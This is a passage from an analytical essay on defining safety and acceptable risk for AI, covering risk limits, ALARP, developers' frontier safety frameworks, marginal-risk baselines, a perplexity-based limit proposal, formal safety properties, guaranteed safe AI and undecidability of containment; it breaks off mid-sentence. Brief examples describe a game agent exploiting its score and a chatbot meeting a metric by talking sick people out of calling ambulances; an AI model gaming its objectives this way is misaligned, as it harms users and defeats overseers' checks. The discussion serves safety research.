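No single measure of risk is right for R, because people measure risk for different purposes. Expected harm suits frequent, independent and fairly small harms, such as minor dosing errors. For rare disasters, a better measure is the probability that losses exceed a stated amount, together with a range for that probability. The modal account cannot supply R for a claim that somebody has to sign, because the signatory would already need to know whether the harm will occur. The normic account may describe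 how people often think about their own choices, but it gives no way to add up small risks across millions of users.

The choice is therefore narrower than the philosophical dispute suggests, and a definition can state it exactly. For example, a regulator might have five independent assessors estimate the probability that an AI system will cause more than 100 deaths in a year, and require the highest estimate to be below one in a million. This rule is precise even if all five estimates are wrong, because it specifies the harm, the evidence and the treatment of uncertainty without using "safe" or any synonym.

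## Acceptable risk: where the line is drawn and who draws it

An engineer who estimates the chance of a fatal accident at 1 in 50,000 a year has measured the risk but has not shown that the machine is safe. Showing that it is safe also requires a limit on the risk (L in the schema) and a standard (J) that gives a reason for setting the limit there.

### Safe, accepted and acceptable

Absolute safety is the absence of risk. Almost nothing is safe in this sense, since even a person who stays at home to avoid traffic can fall down the stairs. When people call a car or a bridge safe, they usually mean relative safety, which is risk at or below some level. Justice John Paul Stevens of the US Supreme Court used "safe" in this relative sense in a 1980 case about workplace benzene, writing that it is not the equivalent of "risk-free".

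William Lowrance held in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976) that a thing is safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. ISO/IEC's definition is much the same, because Guide 51 treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. Möller disagrees, and holds that something can be unsafe even though its risk is acceptable.

Lowrance's view explains why no level of risk seems safe or unsafe by itself. A surgeon might call a heart operation safe if it kills 1 patient in 1,000, but nobody would call a toaster safe if it killed 1 owner in 1,000. This is probably because the operation can save a life, while the toaster's benefit is small. If benefits already affect what people call safe, safety and acceptability seem to be the same notion.

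But people are more willing to say that benefits make a risk acceptable than that benefits make a thing safe. A dying patient may reasonably try a drug that kills 1 person in 10, and no doctor would describe the drug as safe. Bomb disposal can likewise be an acceptable risk for the officer who does it and still be unsafe for that officer. Someone who sides with Lowrance therefore can't explain every such case by saying that "unsafe" refers to ordinary users, for whom the risk is unacceptable. A risk can also be unacceptable when the thing that carries it is safe. If a company secretly put a dye in the tap water as a publicity stunt, and the dye had a 1 in 100 million chance of killing each drinker, the water would still be safe by most people's standards, but the company would be wrong to impose even that risk.

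Möller seems to be right about usage. ISO/IEC can still stipulate that "safe" means "of tolerable risk", but then readers of a safety claim can't tell whether the risk is small or just considered worth taking. A company that expected its model to cure several diseases could call the model safe despite a 1 per cent chance of disaster, because it considered the cures worth the risk. If the limit for calling a thing safe were separate from the limit for permitting it, the company would have to admit that the model was unsafe and then argue for releasing it anyway.

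Accepted risk is the risk people do accept, while acceptable risk is the risk they ought to accept. Families accepted asbestos in their homes for decades because they did not know what it did, and some parents refuse vaccines whose risk they ought to accept. Braun and colleagues prefer the word "tolerable" because "acceptable" is easily confused with "accepted", and they warn that a system can meet a technical limit without the public accepting it. But Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as risk that society accepts, so the change of word does not help much there.

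### Limits, trade-offs and comparisons

The simplest way to draw a line is to publish a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable" and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". A risk between the two is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

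An English appeal court explained "reasonably practicable" in 1949 in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. An employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and may leave the risk in place only if these would be grossly disproportionate to it. Suppose a second cooling pump would cost £20 million and prevent two expected deaths over the life of a plant, and the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million. The pump would cost five times its £4 million benefit. The operator can do without it if gross disproportion starts at three times the benefit, but must buy it if gross disproportion starts at ten times. The rule is therefore not circular, but it can't settle the case without a figure for that threshold.

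An ordinary cost-benefit analysis permits a risk when its benefits exceed its costs, so it would reject the pump at once. This test is exact as long as every cost and benefit has a price. Ziosi and colleagues think the method is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty, and note that it works poorly for harms that nobody can quantify.

Regulators can also avoid naming an acceptable level of risk by comparing a new system with an old one. European transport regulation uses a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", under which a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. An AI signalling system for trains could pass this test without anyone deciding how many railway deaths are acceptable. The drawback is that the limit is whatever risk people previously tolerated, so the replacement for a very dangerous system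 may be nearly as dangerous.

The word "overall" also allows gains for some people to offset losses to others. The researchers Koopman and Widen call this "risk subsidy", a phrase that Braun and colleagues borrow. Suppose self-driving cars cut road deaths in a city from 100 a year to 80, while deaths among cyclists rise from 10 to 25. The cars pass a test on total deaths, even though two and a half times as many cyclists die. A limit for each group of road users would prevent this, but someone would have to choose the groups.

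### One in a million, a billion times

A limit on the risk of death also has to specify whose death. If 50,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance every year of dying because of it, the plant will kill about five people a year. If 1 in 10,000 is instead the yearly chance that the plant kills anybody, it will cause a fatal accident about once in 10,000 years.

The difference is much larger for AI products because they can have so many users. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, each with a one-in-a-million chance of dying because of it in a given year. Each user's risk would be at the edge of "broadly acceptable" by the British figures, but the chatbot would cause about 1,000 deaths a year. A regulator who capped expected deaths at 100 a year would reject the chatbot unless its maker reduced each user's risk to one in 10 million.

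A product can also meet the societal limit but fail the individual one. If ten people use an experimental implant that gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance of death every year, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 a year, far below the cap, but each person faces 1,000 times the risk that the chatbot's users do. The individual limit keeps any one person from bearing too much risk, while the societal limit restricts the total harm to the public. Because meeting one limit doesn't guarantee meeting the other, the claim that a product's risk is "below the limit" is ambiguous unless it specifies which limit applies.

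Small risks accumulate for a single person too. Someone exposed to 1,000 independent sources, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing them in a given year, has a total risk of about 1 in 1,000 that year. That is ten times the upper British figure, even though each source would count as broadly acceptable on its own. In the benzene case, Stevens gave a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water as an example of a risk that clearly could not be significant. Yet if 230 million Americans took four such drinks a day, more than 300 would die every year.

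A risk's small size alone does not justify adding it to the others. A limit on each source also encourages companies to split up their products, since an assistant that exceeds the limit might comply if its maker sold it as ten products. A budget would be harder to evade. The regulator would set a limit on total risk and then divide it among the sources, as a government might do with pollution permits.

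AI developers have mostly not attempted such totals. Ziosi and colleagues find that the developers' safety frameworks, which set out how companies will manage catastrophic risks, treat each kind of risk separately and do not address the combined risk. A model could therefore be within the limit for each kind of catastrophe even though its chance of causing at least one was well above that limit. Adding up the risks would require a common scale for very different harms, and it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable, however low the others are.

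### Capability thresholds and marginal risk

A nuclear regulator limits the chance of death, whereas the companies that build the most capable AI models set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. OpenAI, for example, has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. A model crosses it if it makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months.

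It makes sense to monitor a model's abilities because developers can test for them before release, when there is no accident record to consult. But if the number of criminal groups using a model rose tenfold, the risk would rise even though the model's abilities had not changed. Ziosi and colleagues observe that some companies treat a threshold as a point at which to halt a release, while others treat it as one of a series of points at which safeguards become stricter. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin in case a test misses something or a safeguard fails, but many developers do not include one.

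Researchers at SaferAI graded twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They found that none of the twelve stated a risk tolerance that combined probability with severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For misuse, xAI set its figure at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These figures specify which harms count (H in the schema) but not how probable those harms are allowed to be, so a company could adopt either definition and accept a 1 in 10 chance of the harm or a 1 in a billion chance.

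Other frameworks were vaguer. Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened" or "severe". Meta had the best score for setting a risk tolerance, at 22 per cent. The grades involve judgement and cover only what companies wrote down, so a developer may have a stricter limit that it has not published. However, people outside the company can't use an unpublished limit to check a claim that a model is safe.

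Developers also rely on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to a baseline, but companies use different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues list human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models as baselines. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses that let them consider competitors' practices. If another company released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards, because Anthropic's release would then add little risk.

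A company deciding whether to release one model can reasonably argue that withholding it protects nobody if criminals can already use an equally capable one. But if the baseline moves with each release, total risk can keep growing. Suppose regulators allow any release that raises total risk by no more than 10 per cent over its present level. Ten successive releases could each add the full 10 per cent and pass, leaving total risk at 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times its starting level. Critics call this the "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that fails to notice its water slowly heating. If regulators had fixed the baseline before the first release, the second would have failed, because it would have brought total risk to 1.21 times the baseline.

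Using competitors' models as the baseline causes another problem. If two companies have released equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change almost nothing, even though withdrawing both would remove the danger. Preemption causes the same problem for the comparative account of harm, which compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. On that account, a heart attack that kills Batman seems not to harm him if a cannonball was about to kill him anyway. A regulator can avoid the problem by comparing the combined risk of all the models with the risk at a fixed date.

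### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development with a much more exact yardstick, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. The yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. As the model reads a passage, it gives a probability to each possible next word. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the word that actually came first, p₂ to the second, and so on up to p_N, then

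perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

The number inside the outer brackets, including its minus sign, is called the loss. If a model gave the four words of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, its perplexity would be 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. In practice, the units are often pieces of words. Better models have lower perplexity.

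In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, say they want limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than people, can become relative to humans. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises their two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab must show that it has enough safeguards before passing one. Altman and Brockman describe perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ". They also argue that cautious labs will fall behind unless the rules are shared. They do not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for violations.

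Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. But loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, when developers reward a model for doing well at tasks such as coding and solving science problems. Kaplan argues that the measure therefore leaves out much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that a limit on it would lead them to do more reinforcement learning instead.

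The proposal is a good test of whether an exact quantity can stand in for acceptable risk. The definition of perplexity is not circular, since it refers only to words and probabilities, and anyone with access to the model could calculate it for a fixed test text. But a lab that had secretly trained on the test text would get a much lower score without its model being more capable in general. A lab that wanted to stay within a limit could raise its score by leaving some ordinary text that its model did not need out of the training data.

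Even an honestly obtained perplexity score would not measure risk. Two models with the same perplexity can differ in whether they work as agents, what they have learned from reinforcement learning and who is using them. Speed limits also rely on a proxy, but regulators have many years of accident records that connect speed with deaths, and nobody has comparable records for perplexity.

The rest of the proposal still depends on acceptable risk. A lab may pass a limit once it has "enough" safeguards, which presumably means enough to make the risk acceptable. Perplexity can determine when somebody has to make that judgement, which would be useful because labs could not then put it off indefinitely, but it does not help them make it. In Pachocki's slightly more definite version, as Kaplan describes it, labs would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had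 reached a particular milestone. If labs could define that milestone by a test of monitoring, the rule would specify exactly when they must stop and when they may continue, but the risk it allowed would still be unknown.

### Whose values count

Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. ISO/IEC base the tolerable level of risk on "the current values of society". Neither specifies which society. A chatbot made in California may have users in a hundred countries and harm people who have never used it. If a model helped someone design a contagious pathogen, the disease could reach countries that had banned the model.

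The relevant values also change with circumstances. Braun and colleagues point out that people will tolerate more risk from an air-defence system in wartime than in peacetime. Under an American military standard, the authority that buys a weapon accepts the risk that remains after engineers have reduced it, though other people may bear that risk.

People within a single society also accept different levels of risk. Suppose 40 per cent of citizens would accept a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 from some technology, 35 per cent would accept 1 in 100,000, and 25 per cent would accept no more than 1 in 10 million. The average of these limits is about 1 in 23,000, the median is 1 in 100,000, and the highest level everyone would accept is 1 in 10 million. "Society's values" could refer to any of these three figures, and the average is more than 400 times the level everyone would accept.

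The engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from the risks and benefits of technologies already in use. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues instead asked people directly how much risk they would accept. They had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, rate the risks, benefits and acceptable risk levels of 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought most of the existing risks were too high. They would accept more risk from activities with greater benefits, but their answers also depended on other features of the risk, including whether people took it voluntarily, could control it or dreaded it.

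The sample was small and not very typical of Americans, so its ratings cannot be used to set any limit on acceptable risk. But the participants thought that many of the risks they lived with every day should be lower, which shows why the risks people tolerate are poor evidence of the risks they find acceptable.

Some influences on people's survey answers should not affect the standard. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, regards voluntariness and the distribution of risks and benefits as legitimate ethical concerns, but thinks it may be irrational to care whether a risk is familiar, nearby or visible. If so, a survey alone cannot set L, because someone has to decide which reasons behind the answers count. Voluntariness would matter a great deal for AI, since people who ask a chatbot for medical advice have some choice about the risk, while hospital patients have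 none when a criminal uses AI to steal their records.

### Totals and individuals

Philosophers have proposed many principles for deciding which risks are acceptable. Some compare total benefits with total harms, and others set a condition that must be met for each person exposed, such as informed and voluntary consent. Hansson proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if and only if the exposure is part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to ...".

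To see how far these principles differ, imagine an AI service that is worth $10 a year to each of its billion users and is expected to cause 1,000 deaths a year. In one version, the users share the risk equally, at 1 in a million each. In the other, 10 million people who do not use the service bear all the risk, at 1 in 10,000 each.

| Rule | Users bear the risk | Bystanders bear the risk |
|---|---|---|
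| Benefits exceed costs, at $5 million per death | Passes | Passes |
| At most 100 expected deaths a year | Fails | Fails |
| At most one in a million for any person | Passes | Fails |
| Informed consent from everyone exposed | Passes if users know the risk and agree | Fails if any bystander refuses |
| A fair system that benefits each person exposed | Probably passes | Fails unless bystanders gain in some other way |

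The cost-benefit rule cannot distinguish the two versions, because in both the benefits come to $10 billion and the deaths are valued at $5 billion. This is a serious weakness, since the bystanders are right to object that they are dying for other people's convenience. Requiring consent would give the bystanders a veto, but it would give everyone else one too, so a single person could stop a power station, a new road or a vaccination programme whose recipients shed a little live virus. Consent works well in medicine, where a doctor can treat only the patients who agree, but badly for risks that can't be limited to the people who accept them.

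Contractualist philosophers ask whether a risk could be justified to each person who bears it, rather than whether each person actually consented. The answer can depend on when they ask. Before anyone has died, each user of the service faces a one-in-a-million risk in return for $10, which many people would think is fair. A year later, about 1,000 users have died so that the others could have $10 each, which is hard to justify to those who died. Contractualists disagree about which moment matters. Requiring a justification to the eventual victims could rule out driving and most other useful activities, while considering only each person's chances beforehand gives results close to those of cost-benefit analysis whenever everyone shares the risk equally.

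Some of these principles would also make a definition of safety circular. Van de Poel lists one, from Maheshwari and Nyholm, that permits a risk if it does not give the person imposing it arbitrary power over the "range of safe options" open to the person exposed. This may be a good principle for political philosophy, but a definition of "safe" cannot use it without a separate account of which options are safe. The principles about cost, consent and fairness avoid this problem, at least as worded here.

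A decision-maker who is unsure which principle is right might try to combine them. Van de Poel examines one such method, using the example of a government choosing between no lockdown, a partial lockdown and a full one during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government has some confidence in each of three moral theories. It scores every option under every theory, multiplies each score by its confidence in that theory, and adds up the results for each option.

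| Option | Utilitarian (30% confidence) | Priority to the vulnerable (50%) | Libertarian (20%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

A full lockdown wins. But moral theories do not come with numerical scores, and nothing determines how many libertarian points equal one utilitarian point. Doubling all the libertarian scores leaves the libertarian ranking unchanged, but the option of no lockdown then wins with 38. Advocates of the method suggest using rankings alone when scores are unavailable, with one point for a theory's worst option, two for the next and three for the best. Weighted by the same confidences, a partial lockdown then wins with 2.3 points, against 2.0 for a full lockdown and 1.7 for none. The same government, with the same moral views, can therefore reach any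 of the three decisions depending on how it scores the options.

Van de Poel also objects that a government could not justify the result to its citizens, because a weighted total is not a reason that anyone holds. The proposed alternative is deliberation, in which decision-makers weigh principles, facts and judgements about particular cases against each other until they fit together. This seems a better way to reach a decision that people can defend, but two groups who deliberate carefully could still choose different limits.

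### Who sets the limits for AI

A public regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures in aviation, but developers of the most capable AI models have largely set their own limits. Meta's framework allows work to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Singhal points out that Meta decides what counts as acceptable. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but the developer still chooses the limit, and a vague limit is harder to violate.

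The public has had almost no part in deciding how much risk developers should tolerate. Stelling and colleagues gave nearly every developer 0 per cent for seeking outside guidance or public input on this. Google DeepMind received 10 per cent for drawing on relevant research and on information shared through industry forums, neither of which involves asking the people at risk. No company documented a process for setting its tolerance. The companies cannot use these frameworks to show that a model is safe by Guide 51's definition, because they have collected very little evidence of what level of risk society accepts.

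Public participation would require deciding who is entitled to take part. For self-driving vehicles, an engineering standard that Ziosi and colleagues cite lists pedestrians, taxi unions, urban planners, parking enforcers and disability advocates, among others. A comparable list for a general-purpose model would include nearly everyone. Researchers have proposed panels drawn from many affected groups, but methods for involving such groups systematically are still limited.

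A panel could at least make J exact. For instance, a regulator might choose 500 people by lot from every country where a model is available, give them the evidence and the arguments on each side, and set L at the median of the limits they voted for. People could still dispute whether 500 is enough, whether the median is fair to a frightened minority, and why countries that banned the model have no seats. Those disputes are about whether the procedure is good, and the limit would be definite however they were settled.

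However, the definition would be circular if the regulator asked the panel to vote on how much risk is safe, because the members would need their own notion of safety to answer. The regulator could instead ask how many deaths a year, and among which people, they would permit in return for the model's benefits.

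## Definitions by intention, specification, low impact or approval

Any limit on expected harm requires a list of harms. Some researchers try to avoid needing one by defining safe behaviour in terms of what people intend a system to do, which states a written specification forbids, how much the system changes its surroundings, or what well-informed people would approve of.

### Doing what people intend

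On the simplest of these definitions, a system is safe if and only if it does what its designers or users intend. Anyone who knows those intentions can check this without a theory of harm. Ullrich and colleagues start their definition of AI safety with systems that function as intended, then add clauses about risk and harm.

The definition works best for machines that pursue the wrong target. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a game-playing agent rewarded for its score. Its designers want it to finish the game, but it may discover that some unwanted behaviour earns far more points. A similar fault in a system that runs a power grid could be disastrous, and "it isn't doing what we meant" would describe the fault well. But nobody would call the game-playing agent unsafe, so a system can fail to do what its designers intended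 and still be safe.

A system can also be unsafe while doing what someone intends. Suppose a criminal asks a language model for a program that locks a hospital's files until the hospital pays, and the model writes one that works. A defender of the definition can reply that the designers' intentions take priority over the user's, and that the designers meant the model to refuse. This reply covers ordinary misuse, but it fails if the designers are criminals too, because a model they trained to attack hospitals would count as safe when it did so.

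The definition can fail even when nobody is malicious. Suppose a farm manager tells a drone to spray the north field at noon, without knowing that people are picking fruit there, and the drone obeys. One could reply that the drone frustrated the manager's wider intention not to poison anyone, but the manager may never have thought about the pickers. The reply then depends on what the manager would have wanted after learning the facts, which is closer to approval than to intention. It also wrongly counts the drone as safe if the manager knows about the pickers and doesn't care.

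In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that such definitions confuse safety with system requirements. A system requirement turns what the people behind a project want into a function. For example, a self-driving car must get into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement limits the harm the car may do while meeting that system requirement. In Khlaaf's example, the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

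The safety requirement can rule out a lane change that meets the owner's intention. Suppose the car is about to move at 20 metres per second into a lane where another car is approaching at 30. If the gap is 20 metres, the other driver has to brake at 10²/(2 × 20) = 2.5 metres per second squared to avoid a collision, even with instant reactions, and the requirement forbids the move. If the gap is 30 metres, the necessary braking falls to about 1.7 metres per second squared, and the requirement allows it.

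Kroll and colleagues made a similar argument in 2026, observing that many accidents happen even when everything in a system works as intended. Engineers check whether they built a system correctly and whether it was the right one to build, but these checks generally don't show how a complex system will behave in real use.

This objection to defining safety by intention is convincing, but it does not provide a definition that avoids the concept of harm. Khlaaf defines safety as preventing a system from affecting its environment "in an undesirable or harmful way". The limit on braking is exact, but engineers chose it because hard braking on a busy road can injure people.

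The definition by intention also risks being circular. Most designers intend their systems to be safe. If that intention counts, the definition explains safety partly in terms of safety. If it doesn't count, the definition leaves out the intention that matters most.

### Never reaching a bad state

Computer scientists have used "safety" in a precise technical sense for decades. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties one must prove about a program into two kinds. A safety property states that "something will not happen", and a liveness property states that something must happen. In a later retrospective, Lamport described safety as what a program is "allowed to do".

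One of Lamport's examples has a producer that puts messages into a buffer and a consumer that takes them out. The buffer can hold at most b messages, and the safety property is that the number in it stays between 0 and b. There are too many possible orders of events to test them all. Lamport instead finds a statement that is true at the start, proves that no step by either process can make it false, and shows that the safety property follows from it.

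Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the idea a formal definition. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, σ, and a property as a set of runs. A property P is a safety property if and only if

for every run σ outside P, there is a step i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every continuation β

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ, and σᵢβ is those states followed by β. In other words, any run that breaks the rule has broken it by some definite step, and nothing that happens later can repair it.

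For a hospital's pill dispenser, "never give a patient more than eight tablets in a day" is a safety property, because nothing that happens after the ninth tablet can undo the violation. "Every patient who asks eventually gets a tablet" is a liveness property, because the tablet might still come however long a patient has waited, so no finite record can show a violation. "Every patient who asks gets a tablet within an hour" is a safety property again, because the record shows after an hour whether the patient got one. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property.

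The definition is exact, uses no synonym of "safe", and guarantees that an inspector can identify the moment when something went wrong. But it doesn't specify which events are bad, only that a "bad thing" must happen at an identifiable point. In one of Alpern and Schneider's examples, first-come-first-served, the bad thing is serving someone out of turn. "The smoke alarm never sounds" is also a safety property, and so is "the smoke alarm is never silent for more than ten seconds in smoke". The definition classifies rules by their logical form, so it cannot be used to judge which of these two makes a house safer. Alpern and Schneider acknowledge that good and bad things are "not well-defined concepts".

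A system that does nothing satisfies every safety rule that only forbids actions. Computer Things, a programming newsletter, exaggerates slightly in saying that such a system satisfies all safety properties, since an idle pill dispenser breaks the one-hour rule. An idle insulin pump will never deliver an overdose, but its user may die from lack of insulin. Engineers can fix this by adding "no insulin for too long" to the list of bad states, if they think of it.

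The formal definition also doesn't cover risk. "The pump kills fewer than one user in a million each year" is a claim about how often runs go wrong, so no single run can violate it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, apply similar methods to AI and allow for probabilities. They use "safety" more broadly than Alpern and Schneider, for the most important specifications of correct behaviour. Their approach has three components:

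- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. For each state and action, it gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set lets the modellers express ignorance of the probabilities as well as chance.
- The safety specification, ψ, assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a world model m and a policy π, which is the system's rule for choosing actions.
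- The verifier calculates or estimates ψ(π, m), ideally with a proof that other people can check.

A system is guaranteed safe if the verifier's result lies in "some permissible set". For a self-driving car, ψ might be the probability of hitting a pedestrian in a year, and the permissible set might be all probabilities below one in a million.

These components fill most of the schema for safety claims. The world model describes the context C, the specification covers the harms H and the measure of risk R, and the permissible set is the limit L. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode society's criteria for risk, preferably after collective deliberation, as the standard J. The definition is therefore precise, but it depends on people to supply the contents of each component.

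The approach is most promising for narrow tasks, such as making a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's co-authors, describes how this could work in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (2025). A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper program would check every order against the list. One could then prove that the machine never makes a sequence that is not on the list. The board would still have to judge whether the permitted sequences are harmless, because the proof would not show that.

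It is much harder to write a specification for a chatbot that never gives harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate, and note that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. They suggest starting from Beckers and colleagues' causal definition of harm, which needs a default level of well-being. An alternative is to forbid something easier to measure that usually goes with harm, but a capable system may reduce the measure without reducing the harm. For example, if the specification limited the number of users who call an ambulance after a conversation, a chatbot could meet it by talking sick people out of calling.

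Critics also doubt the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. For example, engineers used formal methods to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proofs ruled out certain internal faults in the program but did not cover the landing itself. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk that a Mars mission will fail.

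Ammann replies that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as the truth lies within the range it allows. Suppose a delivery vehicle travels at 20 metres per second, and its model allows for any braking rate between 5 and 8 metres per second squared. In the worst case it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it always leaves a gap of more than 40 metres, one can prove that it will stop in time without knowing how well the brakes will work on a given day. But on ice the braking rate might be only 2 metres per second squared, and the vehicle would need 100 metres to stop, so it could crash even though the proof was still valid.

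Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this kind of doubt. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 10,000, this minimum probability is about 90 per cent for 1,000 steps, but only about 37 per cent for 10,000.

Ammann's reply seems right about brakes, because engineers know roughly how badly brakes can perform. It is less persuasive about people. One commenter asked how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology, or find a range certain to contain every human reaction. A range wide enough to guarantee that might rule out nearly every conversation.

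Later reviews are also cautious about formal verification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes it as a 100 per cent guarantee given its assumptions, but finds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, identifies specification as a bottleneck because when software translates instructions from ordinary language into formal logic, the result is usually grammatical but often has the wrong meaning. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but it remained unclear how accurate their meaning was.

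A small difference in meaning between an instruction and its formal specification can matter. Suppose a hospital tells a cleaning robot not to disturb sleeping patients, and the software translates this as "never enter a room while the patient is asleep". The robot could enter while the patient is awake and vacuum after the patient falls asleep. A verifier would correctly certify that the robot follows the rule, even though it disturbs sleeping patients.

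The survey also reports that blocking most of an agent's unsafe actions one by one does not reliably lead to a safe result. For example, an agent might cancel a passenger's flight and then be blocked by a safety rule from paying for the replacement. The passenger would be left without a flight even if the verifier judged each action correctly.

### Definable but undecidable

A definition can be exact even if no algorithm can determine in every case whether it applies. Halting is the standard example. A program halts on an input if it eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt.

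*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses Turing's result to argue that nobody can build a perfect detector of harmful programs. For any program T and input I, one can write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then harms people if T halts. The new program is harmful if and only if T halts on I, so a perfect harm detector would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. An older theorem by Henry Gordon Rice extends the result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others don't.

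The proof includes a step called HarmHumans and assumes that carrying it out is a clear case of harm. The same reasoning would apply to a harmless property, such as printing a prime number, so the argument doesn't show that "harmful" is vague.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, accepts the theorem but not the pessimism about AI safety. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but an engineer needs to know about only one. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and CSER replies that engineers could design one that can run only some programs.

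Melo and colleagues develop a reply of this kind. They assume a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. If a model always halts and its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, one can in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and judge every output. The question is therefore decidable, but the check is hardly practical, because an input of only 300 bits has about 10⁹⁰ possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A method that needs less computation is to put the judge between the model and the world and replace every output it rejects with a harmless dummy. The combined system is then acceptable by construction. Melo and colleagues recognise that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge, which is the problem a definition of safety was supposed to solve.

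Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a system may rewrite itself after someone has checked it. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one can check a single fixed, finite system, though perhaps only with an impractical amount of computing. But no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can give lasting certification only to systems that have stopped changing their behaviour.

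The conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. Suppose an AI that controls an infusion pump can rewrite all its own code, but a separate mechanical valve that it cannot alter limits the flow. One can prove that the patient will never get more than the valve allows, however the AI changes. The theorem does show that no general method exists for such proofs, and a valve can guarantee only simple properties, such as a maximum flow.

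*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) adds that any fixed verifier that never certifies a violation will also fail to certify some sufficiently complex behaviour that complies with the rules. A missing certificate is therefore not proof of danger. These results limit how often anyone can apply the definition of safety with certainty, but they do not make the definition less exact.

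### Changing as little as possible

A specification covers only the bad states that somebody thought of. If a robot's instructions don't mention the vase in its path, it may knock the vase over. Low-impact methods try to prevent this without a list, by discouraging large changes of every kind. On this approach, a system behaves safely if it chooses the action with the highest value of

reward − λ × distance from the baseline

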